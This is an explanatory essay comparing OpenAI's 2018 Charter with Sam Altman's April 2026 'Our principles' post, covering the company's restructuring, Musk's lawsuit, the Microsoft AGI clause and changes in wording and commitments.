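# OpenAI's five principles of April 2026 and its 2018 Charter

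## The company that wrote the two documents

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has set out the principles of its work in two short documents. The first, the OpenAI Charter, dates from April 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory. The second, "Our principles", is a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, published on the company's website on April 26, 2026. By then OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and was moving toward a stock market listing. The mission in both documents is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Much else differs, partly because OpenAI itself changed in the years between.

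### A laboratory without shareholders

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, were its co-chairs. Greg Brockman was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, directed the research. The founders thought that human-level AI might arrive with little warning, and they wanted a leading laboratory that could then put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. They meant to publish their work and share any patents. They also wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", so the wide access that Altman stresses in his 2026 post was one of OpenAI's aims before the Charter.

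Musk put $38 million into OpenAI over its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in February 2018. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI said at the time that he left because of a conflict of interest, as Tesla was becoming more interested in AI of its own.

The Charter came out two months later. On April 18, 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he attached the Charter's full text and told the members that this recent document governed how OpenAI approached its mission. He said OpenAI wrote new algorithms and released the code, trained a system to beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2, and produced policy reports on how people might misuse AI, but he mentioned no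 product for sale.

The Charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system meets this definition if it does most paid work better than people do, however it works internally. OpenAI did not say how much work counts as "most" or who would judge. That did little harm in a statement of principles, but it became awkward once money depended on the answer. The Charter then makes commitments under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation.

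### Money for compute

OpenAI had already written in the Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources". Eleven months later it estimated that it would need billions of dollars, much of it for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Fortune noted that many of OpenAI's main rivals belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time.

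On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors but limited what they could earn, to 100 times their investment in the first round. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and only the profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Most people will find that cap loose, and TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would end up like any other AI startup. OpenAI answered that AGI, if it came, would create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe its investors and staff.

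The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake, and a large purple box at the top of the paperwork warned them of this. OpenAI had around 100 employees at this point, a fair guide to its size when it wrote the Charter. It still intended to work on new technology rather than commercial products.

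Microsoft invested that July. OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, a phrase the software developer Simon Willison picked out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). On paper, if OpenAI ever reached AGI, Microsoft, its biggest backer, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

The plan to stay out of products did not last. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. Late that year the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and two of the directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

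### The recapitalization of October 2025

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's leaders saw the capped structure as an obstacle. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* explained that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares, and that the company had to become "an enduring company", something more than a lab and a startup. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the idea of a for-profit company separate from the nonprofit's board. It completed a different arrangement on October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose agreements with OpenAI mention the Charter by name.

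The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public benefit as well as returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. But the two boards were nearly identical at the start. Every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI committed to moving a second director off the company's board within a year.

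The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The cap was gone, and all the owners now had the same kind of stock and would gain in proportion to their holdings. The Foundation also got a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

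Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Under the 2019 rules, the nonprofit would have been paid last but would have received everything above the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a large stake from the first dollar but no longer has a claim to everything above the caps. It therefore gives up the most if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the case OpenAI had in mind when it wrote the Charter. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, defended the change on the grounds that the more the company earns, the more the Foundation has to give away. The Foundation began with a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience". Six months later, Altman used the word "resilience" for the fourth of his principles.

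The company around the Foundation had grown far larger than the laboratory of 2018. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $34 billion. That spending was 34 times what the original donors pledged. By October 2026, OpenAI was looking for another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, with revenue nearing $70 billion, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026).

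### The last week of April 2026

OpenAI's page dates "Our principles" to Sunday, April 26, 2026, though some accounts give April 21. It is a blog post of roughly a thousand words in the "Company" section of the site, with Altman as its only author. Altman (2026) names five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The second is sometimes paraphrased as "user autonomy", which is one of the things Altman promises users under the heading "Empowerment".

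Altman's post doesn't define superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, a much higher bar than the Charter's AGI. Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in stages, so that society and the developer can learn from each before the next arrives. OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights (trained parameters) of GPT-2, an early language model. Altman now calls that worry misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

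Altman mentions no vote by either board and never refers to the Charter. OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on the company's website in August 2026, where OpenAI introduced it as "the principles we use".

On Monday, April 27, jury selection began in Oakland, California, in a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft. Altman mentions neither event in his post, so any link between the three is guesswork, although people who read the post that week would have found it hard not to think of the trial.

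The new terms ended the AGI clause, which had been changing for years. According to press reports recounted by Willison, a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have reached it once its systems could earn the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Charter instead defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most work, so a system could meet one definition without meeting the other. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. As late as February 2026 they said in a joint statement that the definition and the process had not changed.

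Two months later Microsoft had a non-exclusive license through 2032, where before it had been exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is a fifth, according to *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). The announcement does not use the word AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge concluded the same. The terms are hard to read any other way, since both the license and the payments now run to fixed dates whatever OpenAI builds.

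### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had used a charity's money to build a business for their own gain. His legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted Altman removed from the board, the for-profit structure undone, and damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. One of his experts attributed $134 billion of the company's value to Musk's donations. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and stopped funding the venture when they refused.

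After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18 to find that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Because that was the first question on the verdict form, they did not decide what most people had come to hear about, which was whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

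The deadlines differed slightly from count to count. The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off for the first was August 5, 2021, exactly three years before Musk filed in federal court, so he could not sue over earlier harm. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm had existed since 2019. Musk's side argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to settle the point herself because it depended on disputed facts. The jury's role was advisory, but she adopted its finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including against Microsoft, as untimely. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot".

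OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that jurors had found Musk's stories to be only stories. The second claim goes further than the verdict form. Neither the jurors nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes an earlier order in which the judge called the trust question "a toss-up." The verdict is therefore not evidence for either side in an argument about the Charter.

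Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only this announcement. By early December 2026 there was no news that he had filed an appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested a finding of fact would be difficult to overturn on appeal.

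In June, with the threat of a court-ordered breakup gone for now, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. It added that it might wait, because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. On December 4, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reported on an internal memo by Brockman, now OpenAI's president. With a listing planned for 2027 and sales growth reportedly stalled, Brockman had named "time-discounted revenue" as the company's guiding measure, which counts a dollar earned soon as worth more than one earned later.

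## What the two documents say

The Charter is a little over 400 words long, less than half the length of Altman's post. OpenAI published the Charter without an author's name, after two years of work on its strategy and with comments from people inside and outside the organization. Altman writes "we" throughout his post, but TechRadar's reviewer thought his sole byline suggested a personal mission statement. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) describes the post's tone as more personal, more conciliatory and more political than the Charter's.

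The table groups the main clauses by what happened to them. The last column shows whether someone outside OpenAI could check if the company had kept to each clause.

| | Subject | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Altman's post (2026) | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity | Same sentence | No: no agreed measure of benefit |
| Kept | Concentrated power, as a worry | A few words in one promise | Opening argument and first principle | Nothing to check in a worry |
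| Reworded | Concentrated power, as a duty | Avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | "Resist" AI's potential to do so | Partly: many deals are public, but neither verb has a threshold |
| Reworded | Harm | Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity | Minimize catastrophic, local and "corrosive" harm | Partly: only harms that come to light |
| Reworded | Safety research | Do what AGI safety requires and spread it | Make safe systems, continue "great work" on alignment | Partly: outsiders see papers, not whether they suffice |
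| Reworded | Cooperation | Cooperate actively with other institutions | Expect periods of collaboration | Yes, if the partners announce it |
| Absent | Definition of AGI | Outperforms humans at most valuable work | None | Only with an agreed measure of "most" |
| Absent | Success through others | Mission fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others get there | None | No |
| Absent | Fiduciary duty | Owed first to humanity | None | Not by observation |
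| Absent | Conflicts of interest | Always act to minimize them | None | Partly, through disclosed shareholdings |
| Absent | Stop-and-assist clause | Help a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first | None | Partly: the stopping would show, the trigger is open to dispute |
| Absent | Cutting edge | OpenAI must be there | None | Yes, through public tests of AI models |
| Absent | Public goods | Includes publishing most research | None | Partly: nobody outside sees what a lab withholds |
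| New | User autonomy | None | As much as OpenAI "reasonably can" allow | Partly: rules are visible, "reasonably" is a judgment |
| New | Democratic decisions | None | Labs should not make key decisions alone | Yes, once OpenAI names a process |
| New | Infrastructure | None | Build a great deal and cut its cost | Yes, for spending and prices |
| New | Economic models | None | Governments "may need to consider" new ones | No promise to check |
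| New | Defence by society as a whole | None | Joint work, with "significant" Foundation money | Partly: grants are public, "significant" has no figure |
| New | Right to revise | None | Update positions and explain the changes | Yes, by comparing versions |

### The mission and the worry about power

In 2026, Altman repeats the Charter's mission sentence almost word for word but omits the definition of AGI in the middle of it. By contrast, the mission statement in the OpenAI nonprofit's tax filings changed six times and eventually lost its references to safety, according to Fortune (2026). The 2016 version, which Willison found in those filings, does not mention AGI. OpenAI's goal then was to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, and it wanted to share its plans openly along the way.

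In the 2018 Charter, the sentence after the mission committed OpenAI to trying to build safe and beneficial AGI. In the 2026 principles, Altman gets to safe systems only under the fourth, where he writes that OpenAI needs to make them and to continue its "great work on technical alignment", meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Charter committed OpenAI to doing "the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other developers to adopt it. That wording is more demanding, because a laboratory could do great work on alignment for years without completing the research that safety requires.

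The 2026 principles give far more space to the worry about concentrated power than the 2018 Charter does. In his fourth paragraph, Altman presents a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralized among people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he leaves out another possibility, a market of many competing providers.

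OpenAI's promise about concentration of power has become vaguer. The 2018 promise concerned OpenAI's own conduct. If OpenAI sold a system to a customer who used it to dominate others, a critic could ask whether the sale had enabled an undue concentration of power. The word "unduly" left room for argument, but the argument would have been about a particular decision. In Altman's 2026 wording, the danger lies in the technology and OpenAI is one of those resisting it, and a company can describe almost any policy as resistance.

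Altman concedes that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone, a concession absent from the Charter. OpenAI had already written in a 2023 post on governing superintelligence that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default settings of AI systems. It admitted then that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and Altman does not name one either.

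In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to cooperate actively with research and policy institutions, with no time limit. In the 2026 principles, Altman expects "periods" in which OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers, but he gives no dates and names no specific partners. His reason is that OpenAI would need to be sure it had sufficiently solved the worst problems "before proceeding further with our work", which describes a possible pause in its own development. In the Charter, OpenAI undertook to stop anything only if a rival worth helping came close to building AGI. Desmarais (2026) picked out Altman's sentence in her Euronews comparison, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, but that sentence has had much less attention than the clauses that disappeared.

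### What Altman left out

The post omits the Charter's definition of "AGI", so the term has no fixed meaning there. Neither does "truly general AI", which Altman wants to put in the hands of as many people as possible. The Charter's definition was loose, but people could use it to argue about whether a given system qualified.

The 2026 principles also omit the Charter's statement that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. The stop-and-assist clause, the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to start helping it, makes sense under that definition of success, because OpenAI could succeed even if another project built AGI first. Altman does write that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, but he is talking about defending society against AI's risks and does not address who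 builds AGI.

Altman also leaves out the Charter's line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary has to put someone else's interests ahead of their own, as a trustee does for a trust's beneficiaries. The closest thing in the post is a "responsibility" to build and deploy AI in a way that minimizes harm. Altman asks more of OpenAI than the Charter did in one respect, because he extends this responsibility to local harms and damage to society as well as to catastrophes. But any carmaker has a responsibility to limit the harm its cars do, without having to put the public ahead of its shareholders.

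In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources but would "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among its employees and stakeholders. Altman defends the purchases of compute, the data centers and the gap between spending and revenue. He does not mention conflicts of interest, although the caps on investors' returns had been removed six months earlier and the possible conflicts were larger than in 2018.

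Press comparisons also reported a change on competition. Desmarais wrote in a subheading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable guess about its intentions, but Altman does not raise the matter, and the promise to step aside was still on OpenAI's website months later. Business Insider's comparison of April 27, which index.vn appears to have reposted, goes further, arguing that OpenAI implicitly says it will put its competitiveness ahead of AI for everyone. It quotes as evidence the passage in which Altman imagines having to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

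The passage does not support that reading. Altman means that users might one day get less freedom so that society gets more protection, and no form of the word "compete" appears in his post. In the Charter, though, OpenAI did insist on keeping up with other developers. It wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Perhaps Altman saw no need to argue for this in 2026 because OpenAI was already there.

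The 2026 principles also omit OpenAI's promise to provide public goods. In 2018 these included publishing most of its AI research. OpenAI expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and to put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards. Because it gave this warning, the decline in publishing is a poor example of a broken promise. But OpenAI was supposed to keep sharing safety research even as it published less, and Altman does not renew that commitment.

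### What the Charter lacked

OpenAI wrote the Charter before it had much to sell, and the words "user", "product" and "service" do not appear in it. Altman writes about all three in the 2026 principles, saying that people should be able to do "increasingly valuable tasks" with OpenAI's services and should have very broad latitude in how they use them. Where the effects are uncertain, he says, OpenAI will be cautious at first and relax its limits as evidence comes in.

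The economic material is new too. Altman argues that shared prosperity depends on building huge amounts of AI infrastructure and making it much cheaper, and that governments may have to find new ways for everyone to share in the gains. Desmarais points out that OpenAI had made some of these suggestions to governments shortly before.

OpenAI's safety plan in the Charter was to make AGI itself safe, whether OpenAI or another careful developer built it. Altman also wants society to be able to defend itself if dangerous systems appear. If a very capable model made it easier to create a new pathogen, he would want countermeasures that work against any pathogen. If models became better at breaking into computers, he would want defenders to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He says such defenses are not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

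Several of these ideas are not in the Charter, but OpenAI had expressed them before it published the 2026 principles. In its post on governing superintelligence, for example, OpenAI argued that individual users should have a lot of control over how their AI behaves, within wide limits that the public sets.

The documents differ more sharply on revision. OpenAI expected the Charter to guide it throughout the development of AGI and included no procedure for amending it. Altman makes changing course one of the five principles, which The Decoder's reviewer read as explicitly reserving the right to do so. Altman's condition is that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change. The changes since 2018 would have been a natural place to start, but he explains only one of them, the change of mind over GPT-2, and none of the omissions in the table.

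### Twelve mentions of AGI against two

The 2018 Charter mentions AGI 12 times, and the 2026 post mentions it twice. The South Korean outlet Digital Today gives these counts, citing Business Insider, and they are the figure commentators like best. One of the post's two mentions is in the mission sentence, and the other refers to "other AGI efforts", meaning OpenAI's rivals. The post is more than twice as long as the Charter, so the term's frequency fell even more than the count did. The frequency of other words changed as well.

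| Word or phrase | Charter | 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 12 | 2 |
| AI, standing alone | 5 | 15 |
| humanity | 4 | 1 |
| user, users | 0 | 3 |
| safe, safety | 8 | 3 |
| harm, harms | 1 | 3 |
| commit, committed | 5 | 1 |
| we will | 3 | 6 |
| we believe | 1 | 5 |
| we want | 0 | 3 |
| we need | 0 | 6 |

These numbers are good evidence of what each document emphasizes. The Charter centers on a single future technology, and nearly all its promises concern what OpenAI would do before or when that technology arrived. Altman writes mostly about AI that people already use and that keeps improving.

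Counts of the abbreviation "AGI" are poor evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in building it. They miss "truly general AI", which Altman calls OpenAI's goal, and the still more ambitious "superintelligence", which he mentions once. Six weeks later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan for the company, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). TechRadar reported that the two men reaffirmed the commitment to AGI. By November the favoured word had changed again, to "superintelligence". In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. heise's writer was therefore right to say that Altman had defused AGI "rhetorically".

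Word counts also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted keywords in 424 articles that OpenAI put on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Mentions of "policy" peaked at 143 in 2017, but most of the early mentions used the word in a technical sense. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, a policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action. The article that used "ethics" most often announced a new compliance officer whose old job title at Uber included the word. Altman's post uses "power" three times, once to mean computing power.

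The fall in "safe" and "safety" from eight mentions to three also needs careful reading, because two short texts can't show that OpenAI had stopped talking about safety. Wilfley and colleagues counted 30 such mentions across OpenAI's website in 2018 and 687 in 2024. Those are raw totals, which grow when a company publishes more, and they don't measure safeguards. "Harm" is more frequent in the post than in the Charter, partly because Altman discusses what can go wrong when people use a product.

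### From "we commit" to "we believe"

A company that writes "we commit" takes on an obligation that it can later break. "We believe" expresses an opinion and "we want" expresses a wish, and a company can sincerely hold both while doing very little about them. The Charter uses "commit" or "committed" five times, once to introduce all the principles and then for particular undertakings, such as safety research and public goods. In the 2026 principles, Altman uses the word once, in the last sentence, where he writes that OpenAI is "committed to doing our part to make the future better than the past", though it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking that commitment.

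Business Insider's comparison, in the version on index.vn, described this as a move from commitments to suggestions for the whole technology industry. That is broadly right, but one of its examples is wrong. It lists "we will" as a typical Charter phrase, but Altman uses it six times, twice as many as the Charter and at about the same rate for the length of his text. Two of those uses are in one sentence near the end, where he says that OpenAI will make mistakes and learn from them. The other four are real promises to resist the concentration of power, work with others on new risks, spend the Foundation's money on that work, and be open about changes to the principles.

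"We need" is harder to interpret, because it is often unclear who "we" are. Altman plainly means OpenAI when he writes that "we need to build products", and everyone when he writes that "we need a society-wide approach" to pathogens. The need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure could be OpenAI's business plan or a task for the world. Business Insider's writer took it as a task for the world. Readers would have to settle which he meant before they could hold OpenAI to the sentence.

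The Charter, too, contains some lines that are not firm promises. OpenAI would "strive to lead" in some areas and "seek to create" a global community. Even its firmest commitments depend on words such as "unduly", "diligently" and "value-aligned", and OpenAI did not say who would decide what they meant. The two documents differ mainly in what OpenAI would have to do. Under several of the Charter's commitments, it might have to turn down a use of its technology, give away research or help a competitor. Altman's most specific promises in 2026 require less sacrifice, because OpenAI can explain a change of principles in a blog post and the money for resilience comes from the Foundation.

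Those two promises are nonetheless the easiest to check. Anyone can compare later versions of the principles with the April 26 text and look for an explanation of any changes. Anyone can also see where the OpenAI Foundation spends its money, and it lists AI resilience as one of its three initial programs, beside life sciences. Outsiders can check only part of Altman's account of OpenAI's spending. They can confirm that the company bought huge amounts of compute while its revenue was comparatively small, but not that a "fundamental belief" in universal prosperity was the reason.

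OpenAI soon left both of the checkable promises out of its own summaries. In its public policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) presented the five principles as its guide to building AI and dealing with governments, but reprinted only the first sentence of each. The promise to explain changes and the promise of Foundation money both come later in Altman's paragraphs. The principles are shorter still on the company's standing policy page, *Our approach to public policy*, where "Universal prosperity" is now "Prosperity" and "We will resist" has become "Resisting". OpenAI still uses the older verb "commit" in the June agenda, where it writes "We commit to paying our own way on energy", so that its data centers do not raise electricity prices for others.

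## OpenAI's case for the principles

Altman's post is short on reasons. He and his colleagues gave most of them elsewhere, in essays, policy papers and interviews between 2023 and late 2026. Together these make a fuller argument than the post does alone:

1. AI far more capable than today's is coming, and it would come even if OpenAI stopped building it. Altman takes this for granted in the opening of his post.
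2. Either a few companies will hold the power that such AI brings, or people at large will, and the world will be much better off if people do. The principle of democratization starts from this choice.
3. People will hold that power if everyone can use very capable AI for their own ends and if democratic processes settle the key decisions about it. Empowerment covers the use and democratization the decisions.
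4. Access for everyone takes huge amounts of cheap compute. Altman makes this point under universal prosperity.
5. Very capable AI will bring dangers that no laboratory can handle alone, so society needs defences of its own. Altman calls this resilience.
6. Nobody can foresee enough to fix the right rules now, hence adaptability.

OpenAI concludes that a company with its mission should get capable AI to as many people as it can, build the compute this requires, help society defend itself, and revise its own rules as it learns.

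### The reasons behind the premises

*Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, explained why OpenAI builds superintelligence. They expected benefits from the technology, and also thought that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They argued that because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps rising, a ban would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. If they were right, others would build superintelligence even if one company abstained.

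On April 10, 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman wrote a blog post about the rivalries in his industry. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him comparing the wish to be "the one to control AGI" with the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts most of those who touch it. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. He also wrote that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes that line with approval before objecting to OpenAI's lobbying.

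In August he told the podcaster David Senra that power might end up with a few people because those frightened of losing control of AI may feel they "should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered ...*, took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, who wants more government regulation. The concern is serious whoever the target was, because a rule that keeps a dangerous model away from most people also leaves it with the few who are allowed to use it.

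To explain why access to AI would give people power, OpenAI mostly gives examples, such as someone using it to start a small business or to make sense of a legal decision. The general idea seems to be that large organizations have an advantage over individuals partly because they can hire lawyers, programmers and analysts, and that this advantage would shrink if everyone could get such help for next to nothing. In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, Altman imagined that anyone in 2035 could call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined. His case does not rest entirely on access, since the April principles ask for democratic decisions "in addition to" it. The objection that access to ChatGPT does not give people a vote therefore does not refute his case.

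Compute matters to the argument because someone has to ration it when it is scarce. In a post called *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) wrote that 10 gigawatts of compute, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth. With too little compute, someone would have to choose between the two. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

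Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, added a business argument in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). She argued that better and cheaper AI attracts more users, whose money pays for more research and infrastructure, which make AI better and cheaper again. The day before her post, OpenAI had cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. On this account, OpenAI's commercial interest and its mission are aligned, a conclusion that suits OpenAI but may still be right.

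OpenAI wants society to build defences against AI's risks as it did for the internet. A whole field, rather than any single policy or company, reduced the internet's dangers to a level people could live with, through encryption, shared standards, monitoring and emergency response teams. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for something similar for AI, with governments promoting it through industrial policy.

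The case for adaptability rests on OpenAI's record of wrong guesses. Altman's own example is GPT-2. He gave another in the August interview, when he conceded that society and the economy were adapting to AI more slowly than he had expected after GPT-4 came out in 2023. But uncertainty can also be a reason to make promises that are hard to change. People who expect temptation often bind themselves beforehand because they don't trust their later judgment. Uncertainty about what AI will do is a good reason to keep revising the limits on users, but a much weaker reason to leave open how OpenAI will treat its own conflicts of interest.

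### From a laboratory to a mass product

OpenAI was a small laboratory when it wrote the Charter. OpenAI says that by July 2026 its models reached more than a billion active users and two million businesses. A company of that size has to decide what users may ask for, what they pay and how much computing capacity to reserve for them. The Charter gives hardly any guidance on these questions, but Altman's principles at least address them.

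The Charter also suits a world in which AGI arrives as a single event, with one project close to it and the others behind. OpenAI had moved away from that picture by February 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI preferred a gradual transition, in which people could get used to each system and governments could regulate it. If AI arrives gradually, a company needs principles for the systems it is releasing now as well as for the day AGI appears.

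So OpenAI had good reasons to write something new, but they explain what Altman added better than what he left out. Having a billion users is not a reason to drop a fiduciary duty to humanity. If anything, the duty matters more when so many people depend on the company.

### Earlier versions of the argument

OpenAI had made the central argument three years before April 2026. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that "democratized access" would lead to more and better research, "decentralized power" and a broader set of people contributing ideas. It also wanted people to share in the governance of AGI. The same post listed restraints on OpenAI itself: the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, the cap on investors' returns, and a nonprofit that could override for-profit interests and even cancel the company's equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it. These restraints were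 reasons to trust the company providing the access. Altman repeats the argument in 2026 without those reasons, and by then the cap was gone.

*Governance of superintelligence*, three months later, combined freedom for users with tight control over developers. OpenAI proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would have to accept inspections, audits and limits on deployment. Leading developers might also agree to cap how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Companies and open-source projects below that level would need no licence. The post is about keeping superintelligence safe, and OpenAI was willing to give one institution a good deal of power for that purpose. It does not discuss the danger that a few companies might hold too much power.

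By February 2025 Altman was giving more weight to freedom. In *Three Observations* he expected that OpenAI would have to give people more control over the technology than in the past, including by open-sourcing more of it. He accepted that this would mean giving up some safety. He saw one other likely path, in which authoritarian governments would use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. He also worried that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up", and raised the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". He added that just making AI cheaper might achieve much the same.

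Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggested first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The April 2026 principles include both aims but not the sequence. Altman lists work on alignment as one of several safety strategies, alongside releasing successive systems and building up society's defences. This approach is easier to defend for the AI of 2026 than for superintelligence, because there might not be time to learn from a mistake with superintelligence.

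OpenAI drew a similar distinction in *AI progress and recommendations* in November 2025. AI might be a "normal technology" like the printing press, to which society adapts with its usual tools. If so, OpenAI wanted AI at around the current level to spread everywhere with minimal extra regulation, and without a "50-state patchwork" of American laws. Alternatively, superintelligence might arrive at a speed humanity had never seen, and companies would then have to work closely with several governments. OpenAI thought nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. It wanted society to build defences in both cases.

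The same post came closest to the wording of the April principles. OpenAI expected access to advanced AI to become "a foundational utility", on a par with electricity, clean water or food. It said adults should be able to use AI on their own terms within broad bounds set by society, and that helping people achieve their goals should be the "north star". The comparison with utilities is useful, but it also suggests obligations that OpenAI did not propose, since governments often regulate what utilities charge and require them to serve everyone.

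### What OpenAI added in June 2026

OpenAI's public policy agenda of June 3 gave details on some points that Altman had left vague. He had written that governments may need new economic models, and OpenAI now offered to work on tax changes, public wealth funds, safety nets that adapt to circumstances, and portable benefits, which workers keep when they change jobs. For resilience, it proposed wider access to AI tools for people defending computer systems. For access, it pointed to the free version of ChatGPT and supported more AI tools, broadband and devices for schools and libraries. It also reported that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over, which is some evidence that its products are not just for the rich.

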